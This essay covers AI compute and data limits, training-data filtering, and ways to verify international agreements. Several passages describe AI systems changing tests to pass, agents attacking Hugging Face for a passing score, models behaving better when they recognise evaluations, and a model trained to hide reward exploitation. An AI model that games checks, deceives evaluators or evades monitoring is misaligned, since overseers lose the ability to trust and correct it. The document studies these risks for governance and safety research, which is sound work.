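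| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, so restricting data need not harm alignment. But adding the right text helped much more, which supports Barnett's concern about losing access to useful material. The difference remained after all the models had received the same post-training. When given a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on unchanged data made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about aligned AI.

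The experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models, and a deceptive system could also choose the aligned answers. It is better evidence that training data shape a model's representation of how an AI behaves than that they determine the model's goals.

### Would a copyright law slow the right research?

Other commenters on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* were less worried. Lauro Langosco expected any strong restriction mainly to slow capabilities. Langosco agreed that a ban on using conversations with users to improve a model might be harmful, but doubted that the artists' proposals would include one. Jsevillamol thought stricter copyright would not hinder alignment, because the data most useful for it were scores and direct feedback, which are mostly not public.

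Stephen Casper suggested comparing a rule's effect on alignment research with its effect on risky research, and asked for a concrete story in which a copyright law would do more harm to alignment. One such story follows from Pope's argument. Human writing gives a model both abilities and values, but developers may be able to get the abilities elsewhere, for example by rewarding the model for solving problems. If the values are harder to replace, a shortage of human writing would hurt alignment more.

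This is hard to check against existing models. One commenter pointed out that stricter music copyright had already constrained the data for the music generator Dance Diffusion, and asked whether it was less aligned than the image generator Stable Diffusion, but wasn't sure how anyone could tell. Chris Leong worried that a national law would slow responsible projects in Western countries and leave less responsible ones elsewhere unaffected.

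The main US copyright rulings of 2025 were much less restrictive than the law Barnett imagined. In June, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought and scanned, but could not build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books. That same week in June, another judge ruled in Meta's favour because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, though he thought other authors might win with better evidence.

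Rulings like these affect where developers get books and what they pay for them, but do little to change what a model learns, since a company that buys a book can train on the same words as one that pirated it.

### Is an imitator safe?

Pope assumes that a model trained to imitate people will pick up their values. Kosoy worries that it may contain a learned optimiser that imitates people only as long as this serves a different objective. In that case, more human data would make the imitation more accurate without changing the objective.

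By contrast, Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They respond to six arguments that such learners might, most of which involve a dangerous subroutine within the imitator.

Such a subroutine must at some point make the system behave differently from the people it imitates if it is to do harm they would not do. If it does so during training, the system's predictions get worse and training corrects it. Kosoy's scenario therefore requires the optimiser to wait until after training, as in deceptive alignment. The dispute is over whether training would find such an optimiser, and how closely the system would still imitate people in situations unlike its training data.

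If Kosoy is right, restricting human data would hinder alignment relatively little and may prevent a dangerous optimiser. But if Cohen and Hutter are right, human data are among the safest things to train on, and a limit should exempt them. Their conclusion would not necessarily apply to a language model that developers have further trained with rewards, because such a model no longer only imitates people.

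### Removing dangerous knowledge

Targeted filters avoid much of this dispute by removing only material on a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used a language model to collect technical terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier late in training to decide which flagged documents to remove.

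The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous material. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

Next, the researchers tried to put the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier post-training methods. This is only about 0.05% of the amount of text used in the original training, so a determined attacker could easily get the compute for more. Good data might be harder to obtain, since the dataset and tests the researchers used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

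The filtered models still did well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a filtered model with a search engine could look up what it had never learned. Adding a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text largely prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with a helpful passage.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a more precise filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge, such as biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a thirtyfold reduction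 in compute. Both methods worked better in larger models, though Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn from the few examples a filter misses.

A compute limit lacks this kind of selectivity. In the first example, a learned optimiser took 10²⁷ FLOP and an aligned design 10²⁵. If a filter made the learned optimiser take 7,000 times as much compute and did not affect the aligned design, the gap would grow from a factor of 100 to a factor of 700,000. Regulators could then set a limit with much less risk of error. But although medical text is easy to recognise, no one knows which text a filter would have to remove to have this effect on a learned optimiser.

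### Could a filter remove goal-directed search?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts because these come from a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't require specialised knowledge. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic material sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Unlike a precise fact, goal-directed search is a procedure that a model might learn from text on any subject.

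The closest comparable experiment is about in-context learning, which can work by learned optimisation in very small networks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for the feature of ordinary text that produces in-context learning. They suspected pairs of phrases that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". Someone who notices the pattern in one phrase can better predict how the other ends.

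The researchers continued training GPT-2 models on text in which they had replaced the last token of the later phrase in each pair of phrases with a random one. In-context learning accuracy fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. So a learned procedure can depend on an identifiable feature of the data. But these pairs are part of ordinary language. They involved grammar, formatting, repeated words and factual associations, and the two phrases were on average 343 tokens apart. A filter that removed all such pairs would leave very little normal text.

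Goal-directed search would probably be at least as hard to filter out. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour it when tasks are varied and when the model needs to predict people, and both conditions are common in human writing. Novels, emails, court judgments and football reports all describe people choosing between options for a reason. Pope wants models to learn human values from much the same material, so a filter strict enough to remove the examples of planning would also remove most of the evidence of what people want.

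Filtering might work better against deception than against search, because it could target fairly specific knowledge. A deceptively aligned system that knew how developers test and monitor it could more easily behave well only during those checks. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about topics like the monitoring of a model's written reasoning and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. But a model with internet access could look up this information, and one that had taken enough tests might work it out from experience. An AI assistant for alignment researchers would also need to know it, so developers might have to keep a separate, unfiltered model for that work.

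### Replacing human data

A limit on human data would be weaker if developers could train on something else, such as synthetic data. Tice and colleagues used six language models to generate nearly 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, for their experiments. A model as large as the new one could generate the new model's entire training set for about a third of the compute needed to train on it.

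Synthetic text from a language model comes indirectly from people, because the model learned from their writing. It may reflect some of their values, but also the model's mistakes. A regulator that wanted to limit human data would have to decide whether to count the data used to train the model that generated the text. If it didn't count that data, developers could get around much of the limit by training on text from existing models.

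Reinforcement learning in simulated environments depends less on people. The model acts, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way in 2017, by playing against itself without studying human games. The method also suits software and mathematics, because a program can run code or check a proof. Developers can generate as much of this experience as their compute allows, so a limit on human text would give them a reason to train on more of it.

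This could make alignment harder. A model that imitates programmers will usually fix a bug the way a programmer would. If training rewards it only for passing tests, it may learn to change the tests instead, which earns the same reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went much further to get a passing score. A data limit intended to slow AI might therefore shift development from imitation towards the kind of training most likely to produce an unintended objective.

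The size of this shift is uncertain. Developers already use reinforcement learning extensively without a data limit, and it works best when a model succeeds at least occasionally from the start. Outside games with simple rules, this usually requires pre-training on human text. A strict data limit could therefore make reinforcement learning both more attractive and less effective. Such a limit would do little to block the direct route. People learn from far less text than language models do, so an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people might stay within any realistic limit.

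A rule designed to favour imitation would allow training on human writing but restrict training that rewards results. MIRI's draft agreement would do something like this, perhaps unintentionally, because it allows 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model but only 10²³ for further training of an existing one. Reinforcement learning is usually part of that further training. The lower limit would allow learning from human feedback on the scale of InstructGPT, but would prevent much larger amounts of reinforcement learning in a single run. However, a developer who used reinforcement learning from the beginning, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, might have to obey only the higher limit. To apply the rule properly, inspectors would need to know what each training run rewarded and which data it used.

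## What can monitors learn about a training run?

A limit on compute, methods or data works only if somebody can check that developers obey it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this checking into two tasks. Monitors must confirm that the training runs developers declare took place as described and obeyed the rules. They must also confirm that no undeclared runs took place in known or hidden data centres.

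A monitoring system is about as good as its weakest check, because a violator will look for that one. If monitors have a 97% chance of noticing a false declaration but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, they will catch a careful violator about 40% of the time. A determined government could probably evade any single method, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These last three need little preparation and can help with nearly every question a monitor might ask, but nobody knows how well they would work.

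### Where are the chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so a register could record each new chip when it leaves the factory and track it to its data centre. Inspectors could then count the chips there and install cameras to check that none are removed. Inspections need no new technology, and Ansari expects a chip register to require some engineering but no fundamental research.

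A chip could also confirm its location remotely. A server sends it a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within two milliseconds would mean the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, the chips would need better protection from tampering than they have now for this to work against a hostile government.

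Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. They think more work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large facilities. A data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one study, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features visible from above.

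The location of chips is among the least sensitive information monitors might ask for. An enemy could use it to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### How small a cluster must monitors find?

MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in its draft agreement. This assumes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second from each chip:

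16 chips × 730 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

That is roughly an H100's maximum speed. At 40% of that speed, the run would take five years. Even a two-year run would be longer than any before it, and MIRI thinks someone might notice it.

Using more chips shortens the time proportionally. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach each limit, based on MIRI's speed.

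| Limit | Chips for a one-year run | Chips for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 128 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 | 1,280 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 | 128,000 |

Satellites can already detect most of the clusters that monitors would have to find to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, at least if nobody tries to hide them. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require monitors to find clusters of a few dozen chips, which are too small for satellites to detect reliably. The smallest facilities that satellites reliably detect have about 10,000 chips, and a facility of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

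This is why the agreement would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Runs above the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP would also need approval, but 16 H100s outside a monitored facility could reach that threshold in about a week.

The cutoff would have to fall along with the limit as algorithms improved. At sixfold progress per year, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP after about 15 months, and a single eight-chip machine could reach that in less than five months.

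The most detailed work on verification, by Baker and colleagues, considers the use of thousands of chips over several months. They chose this scale partly because monitoring small clusters would be more intrusive and small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement errors. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. So even if Baker and colleagues' six verification layers all worked, they might not be enough to enforce that limit.

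### How much compute did a run use?

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Monitors could use these records to estimate training compute, but the records don't cover developers who own their data centres. Software can also recognise training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where nobody was trying to evade detection.

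Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a method for checking data centres that monitors know about. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and monitors check it. They then add up the chip-hours they could not verify and ask whether those hours would have been enough for a forbidden run.

The share of computation that monitors must account for depends on the limit. At the chip speed MIRI uses, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Monitors would have to account for a little more than two-thirds of that to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 99.7% to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP. A classifier that is right 95% of the time falls far short of 99.7%.

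*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the best-known way to check an operator's register. During training, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model's parameters and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if the parameters did. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check them against the transcript. They can also repeat the training from one intermediate version to see whether it produces the next.

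Random sampling makes this practical. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips took part in an undeclared run, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take only 10²² FLOP.

However, repeating an honestly reported run may not give exactly the same result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same calculation produces 0 on one type of Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Inspectors therefore need a way to reproduce the original chip's arithmetic, or a rule for how large a difference to accept.

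Secrecy is the larger problem, because nobody can repeat a training run without the model, the code and the data. Shavit suggests using a cluster that both sides trust not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Nvidia's chips offer a partial substitute called confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could break current versions. Large training runs also use thousands of chips, and the versions Ansari reviewed did not work across several at once.

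A tamper-resistant meter in each chip would reveal much less. H100s already count their operations, but only to help engineers find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies had started in October 2026, secure meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

Retrofitting could be faster. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose a separate secure processor that monitors an AI chip and issues "receipts" for what data the chip processed and what it did with them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the data that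 enter and leave a cluster. Such a record is evidence of how somebody used the compute, but someone else would still have to decide whether that use was allowed.

Another option is to make large runs physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and connections to the outside that are fast enough to send text to users but too slow to train a model across groups. One group of H100s would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so this could work well for a limit of that size. But the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so MIRI's lower limit would require smaller groups or some additional check.

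Researchers who have reviewed these methods are cautiously optimistic. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think several approaches are workable and that early research could reduce their cost and the security concerns. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. Governments could therefore verify an agreement sooner if they gave their rivals' inspectors more access.

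### Which methods and data did it use?

To enforce a whitelist, inspectors have to compare a developer's code with the methods on the list. They could do this today by reading the code before a run. But they would also need a check like Shavit's, or receipts from the hardware, to confirm that the developer ran that code.

Since MIRI's whitelist would exclude newer methods, somebody would have to decide what counts as a new algorithm. Changing the size of a network clearly does not, and replacing gradient descent clearly does, but much ordinary engineering falls in between. The list would also be hard to write, because companies have methods they used before the agreement but never published. If the list includes these methods, rivals may learn about them, and if it does not, the companies that developed them cannot use them.

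An inspector could immediately tell apart the two maze agents from the earlier example by looking at their training data, but not from a FLOP count. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, inspectors would need software, such as the filters researchers have used to find documents about dangerous biology.

Monitors might verify almost everything about a training run and still miss the data that most influenced the model's behaviour. Baker and colleagues say that their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. An error of a few per cent hardly matters for counting FLOP, but it could matter a great deal for alignment. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, about 1% of the training data was enough to make a model's choices much more aligned.

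Code and data are also among a company's most valuable secrets. For simple rules, an automatic test could examine them inside a sealed system and report only whether the run passed. Petrie and colleagues warn that this works only if software can translate the low-level receipts into the claim the monitor wants to check. That might be possible for "this run did not use that dataset", but they think it may be impossible for some meanings of "this model is safe". A person, or perhaps one day an AI that both sides trusted, would then have to study the receipts.

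### What did the training produce?

If monitors knew every input to a training run, including the chips, compute, methods and data, and could repeat the run exactly, they would get an identical copy of the model. The copy would be as hard to understand as the original, so they still wouldn't know whether it contained a misaligned learned optimiser.

To find out whether a model has become a dangerous learned optimiser, monitors have to examine the model itself, which they can do only once training is under way. Waiting until the end may be too late, so they could test it during training. Baker and colleagues mention tests at regular intervals of compute, and inspectors under MIRI's agreement could pause a run if the results worried them. With ten evenly spaced tests in a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the model would receive at most 10²³ FLOP of training between tests.

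Confidential computing could help prove that the tested model is the one the developer trained. But Scher and Thiergart note that the science of evaluating AI is still young, so many important properties may be impossible to verify even if every security and authenticity problem is solved. Most tests also measure a model's capabilities, not a learned optimiser's objective, which affects how it will behave.

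Testing a model's choices is even harder if the model can recognise the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test does not show that a model is deceptive, but it can change the results. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that special training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of cases. It also found that models broke rules less often when they thought they were being evaluated, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

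This makes it hard to draw conclusions from a good result. Suppose that half of all systems are misaligned, and that a test exposes 60% of those and never fails an aligned one. A system that passes then has a 29% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems usually recognise the test and it exposes only 10% of them, the chance is 47%, close to the original 50%. In both cases, failing the test would be strong evidence of misalignment.

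Interpretability, which examines the inside of a model, is more promising because it doesn't have to rely on the model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

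The experiment shows that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective, but that they may need the material developers most want to protect. It was easier than a real audit because the teams knew there was something to find, and because the objective had left clear traces in the training data, which the researchers had used to create it. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such traces. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet say with certainty why a large model made a particular choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training.

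The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 supports this view. METR's investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning, but could not tell which objective the agents were pursuing. Nobody knows whether examining the main model's parameters would have revealed it.

Evaluation and interpretability can currently find some misaligned learned optimisers, but they cannot certify that a powerful system contains none. Monitors can stop a run if they find a problem, and the compute limit remains as a second safeguard. However, these methods cannot yet support an exemption or licence that depends on showing that a system is aligned.

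### Why rivals may be unable to approve a safe system

Even with much better methods, somebody would have to judge the results. Developers could present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to build or use. Carlsmith thinks this could work reasonably well within one country. A company would submit its safety case to a regulator that does not develop AI, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. The regulator would see the company's secrets but keep them from competitors.

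Rival countries have no obvious equivalent. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, it would probably assume that China would soon have all the details, and China would have the same fear about the United States. Each might also suspect the other of running secret projects on chips that monitors had missed. Every algorithm in the safety case could then speed up those projects and shorten how long a halt stayed effective. Using the estimate of roughly threefold algorithmic progress per year, Carlsmith calculates that a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need just over two years to catch up during a pause. If it obtained an algorithm ten times as efficient, it could catch up at once.

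In Kosoy's model, the secrets would be even more dangerous. A convincing argument that transformative AI is aligned would probably have to include the key algorithms, and anyone who read it could then take the direct route. Governments would have a good reason to keep the argument secret even if they did not care about their lead over other countries.

Carlsmith considers several ways around the problem. Countries could share all their research, but whoever is ahead would give up its lead and might regret it if the agreement collapsed. They could agree never to approve anything, but then no one could legally build an aligned system. One country or coalition could impose restrictions on its rivals without giving them a say in what it approves for itself, which would concentrate a great deal of power. He also mentions more neutral reviewers and AI systems that could inspect a safety case without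 leaking it. But an AI reviewer would have to be trustworthy, and both countries would need a way to confirm this.

Kosoy's approach might have an advantage here if it ever led to a formal proof of alignment, because a computer in a sealed facility could check the proof and report only whether it was valid. Both countries would still have to agree on what the proof should establish, which they could probably discuss without revealing the design. They would also have to agree on whether its assumptions were true of the actual system, and that would require evidence about how the system works.

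## Is it dangerous to lift a limit gradually?

A limit below DRF is too low for any TAI, so it gives alignment researchers more time. But Kosoy warned that if governments then lifted the limit gradually, it would predictably enter the DRF–ARF gap, where developers have enough compute for unaligned TAI but not for aligned TAI. A gradually rising limit has to pass through this gap because DRF is lower than ARF.

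In the first example, DRF was 10²⁴ FLOP and ARF was 10²⁵. A limit that started at 10²³ and tripled every year would reach DRF after about 2.1 years and ARF after about 4.2. For the 2.1 years in between, developers could legally build unaligned TAI but not aligned TAI.

### How long would the limit stay in the gap?

Better algorithms also bring TAI within reach of a limit. Let r be the factor by which governments raise the limit each year, and a the factor by which algorithmic progress reduces the compute that TAI needs. If the limit starts at L, it is L × rᵗ after t years, and by then unaligned TAI needs only DRF / aᵗ. The two are equal when

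t = log(DRF / L) / (log r + log a)

The same calculation with ARF gives the time at which the limit starts to permit aligned TAI. The difference is the time spent in the gap:

log(ARF / DRF) / (log r + log a)

L drops out of this formula, so a lower starting point postpones the dangerous period without shortening it.

The table below uses the tenfold gap from the first example and the ten-thousandfold gap suggested by the comparison of delegative and ordinary learning for an average loss of 1%.

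| Yearly change in the limit (r) | Algorithmic progress per year (a) | Years in a tenfold gap | Years in a ten-thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled | None (a = 1) | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Tripled | 3× | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| Raised tenfold | 3× | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Unchanged (r = 1) | 3× | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Cut to a third | 3× | The limit never crosses the gap | The limit never crosses the gap |

As the fourth row shows, a government can pass through the gap without raising the limit. If algorithms improve threefold per year, a fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP enters the gap after 2.1 years and leaves it after 4.2, just as if the limit had tripled each year and algorithms had not improved. Cutting the limit to a third each year cancels the progress. That works well below DRF, but a government that starts inside the gap will stay there.

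Faster progress makes the dangerous period shorter but also makes it start sooner. If the limit rises threefold and the algorithms improve threefold, the period lasts only about a year but begins after one year instead of two, so researchers have half as long to prepare.

Suppose that each year in the gap carries a 30% chance that somebody builds unaligned TAI. The total risk is then about 53% if the gap lasts 2.1 years and 31% if it lasts 1.05 years. Developers can still build unaligned TAI above ARF, but an aligned project can at least compete from then on.

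### What the formula assumes

In the formula, the compute needed for both kinds of TAI falls at the same rate. If researchers instead reduced the alignment overhead threefold per year while unaligned TAI kept needing 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that started at 10²³ FLOP and tripled annually would reach both frontiers after 2.1 years, when the overhead would have disappeared. If only the compute needed for unaligned TAI fell, the limit would reach DRF after one year and ARF after 4.2, a gap of more than three years. Research done while the limit is below DRF can therefore matter more than how quickly governments raise the limit afterwards.

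DRF itself is fixed, but the first people to learn the key algorithms would probably use them inefficiently and so need more compute than the minimum. The a in the formula describes how quickly this practical requirement falls. The rates measured for language models, from about threefold to sixtyfold per year, may be a poor guide to that rate.

The argument also depends on somebody knowing the key algorithms while the limit is in the gap. If nobody does, nobody can take the direct route, and the limit can pass through the gap without harm. If the algorithms were discovered after the limit had passed ARF, an unaligned project would never be the only one with enough compute. Kosoy's warning therefore applies most clearly to a government that keeps the limit below DRF until alignment theory is finished, then raises it slowly. By then some people probably know the key algorithms, and a slow increase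 would mainly hold back the aligned design.

### The opposite danger

Lifting a limit suddenly could be dangerous too, because companies may build up an overhang by buying chips and improving their algorithms while the limit is in force.

Suppose a five-year limit of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect when the largest training runs used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute companies could afford kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time, to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Ending the limit would then immediately permit a 500,000-fold increase in training compute. Raising the limit threefold per year instead would spread the same increase over 12 years.

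The real jump would probably be smaller, because companies that cannot train large models have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need many to run existing models. A limit also holds back the leading companies most, so more competitors might start from the same position when the limit ended, and each would have a reason to cut corners on safety.

Some people argue against slowing AI down because doing so could create an overhang. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, quotes Paul Christiano's view that avoiding training with human feedback would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, which would slow progress now but speed it up later. Conjecture replies that progress compounds, so even a small acceleration today could bring the first lethal system much closer. This is a reasonable objection to speeding AI up to avoid an overhang,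 but it doesn't help a government decide how to end a limit it already has.

For that decision, the blogger felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends nearly the opposite of what Kosoy's argument suggests. It proposes moving slowly through "critical windows", the ranges of capability in which work to reduce risk does the most good. Gradual progress may also have a political benefit. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it would let people see the danger in existing systems, which would make an agreement between the United States and China more plausible.

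### What can people learn from weaker systems?

The case for lifting a limit gradually depends on learning from intermediate systems. Failures must first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, the next system must be similar enough for the lessons to apply, and people must use the time between steps to act on those lessons. If all three conditions hold, ten small steps are much safer than one big one.

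Kosoy's argument concerns systems that are already transformative. If such a system is misaligned, its first serious failure may be irreversible and may leave nobody to learn from it. Raising the limit slowly inside the gap would give developers more time to build such a system and teach them little they could safely use.

Both warnings can be right about different parts of the scale. Below DRF, every system is weaker than TAI, so raising the limit slowly provides lessons but causes delay. Between DRF and ARF, a government should raise it as quickly as it can. In the first example, it might triple the limit each year for about four years, from 10²² FLOP to just below 10²⁴, then raise it straight to 10²⁶. It would have to stop there, because MRF was 10²⁷.

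This plan is very sensitive to mistakes about the frontiers. If DRF and ARF were both ten times lower than the government thought, the limit would be in the gap for the last two years of the slow phase. If they were both thirty times higher, the jump to 10²⁶ would put the limit in the gap.

The lessons might not apply either. Systems below DRF would mostly use today's methods, whereas the direct route depends on ingredients those methods lack. Four years of careful work on language models might be poor preparation for a very different kind of learning algorithm. But if TAI comes from steady improvements to language models, and no missing ingredient provides a shortcut, the intermediate systems will be similar to the dangerous ones, which makes the case for small steps much stronger.

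An international agreement might also collapse before anyone has decided how to end it. A planned jump can stop between ARF and MRF, but a collapse could let developers use all the compute they have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their proposal, which lets countries keep their AI chips. A country that broke the agreement could move quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if it first had to rebuild a dismantled chip industry.

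### Deciding when to raise the limit

Nobody can calculate DRF in advance, because it is the compute that the most efficient possible method would need, and somebody may always find a more efficient one. ARF is also a minimum, but an aligned design would provide an upper bound. If researchers trained small versions of a design and calculated that a transformative version would need 10²⁵ FLOP, ARF could be no higher than that, provided that the calculation was right and the design was aligned. A regulator has almost no way to tell where ARF lies before such a design exists, and doesn't need its exact value once one does.

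This is a serious problem for a timetable. A rule that triples the limit every January is simple and hard for officials to relax under pressure, but the limit would enter and leave the gap on dates nobody knew, whether or not alignment research had succeeded. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless governments renew it, has the same weakness and might release the whole overhang at once. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses for a different purpose, to stop the institutions that enforce restraint from becoming permanent.

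Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a more general reason to prefer conditions to dates. In one of his models, a decision-maker doesn't initially know whether a new system's risk of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Safety work gradually reduces the risk, and each time it has fallen by a fifth, the decision-maker runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests are weak, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. Even so, the decision-maker does better by launching early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures than by choosing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

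Raising the limit past ARF in one step would satisfy Kosoy's argument if an aligned design were ready first. The regulator would need an upper bound on ARF, which the design supplies, and some confidence that MRF was higher still. But a general increase would allow every developer the same compute from the same day. An unaligned project that had prepared in secret could start training at the same time as the aligned one, and would need less compute to finish.

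#### Approval at each step

Carlsmith doubts that the right model is a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer restraint to continue at every level of capability, with independent reviewers judging a new safety case before each potentially dangerous step.

The general limit can stay below DRF while one approved project goes past it, as with an exempt international project. If that project has an aligned design, it can also approach ARF in small steps without much danger, because an aligned design trained with too little compute is a weaker system.

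The reviewers would have to recognise an aligned system, though they wouldn't have to know ARF. If they had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run at each of five steps, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 23%. Rival countries might not agree to a review at all, for fear of leaking secrets.

Carlsmith would also vary the standard of proof. If illegal projects were catching up, it might be sensible to approve a system that reviewers would otherwise reject. He calculates that a project with 1% of the leader's compute could catch up in about four and a half years if the leader stopped and algorithms kept improving at the rate measured up to 2023. Enforcement therefore matters when lifting the limit as well as while it is in force, since a regulator that cannot find illegal projects will have to accept weaker evidence of safety.

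#### Limits that tighten

Until an aligned design is ready, a regulator could lower the limit as algorithms improve, as Carlsmith suggests. The regulator would need to estimate algorithmic progress but not ARF. If the limit started safely below DRF and fell at least as fast as the compute that unaligned TAI needs, the limit would never enter the gap.

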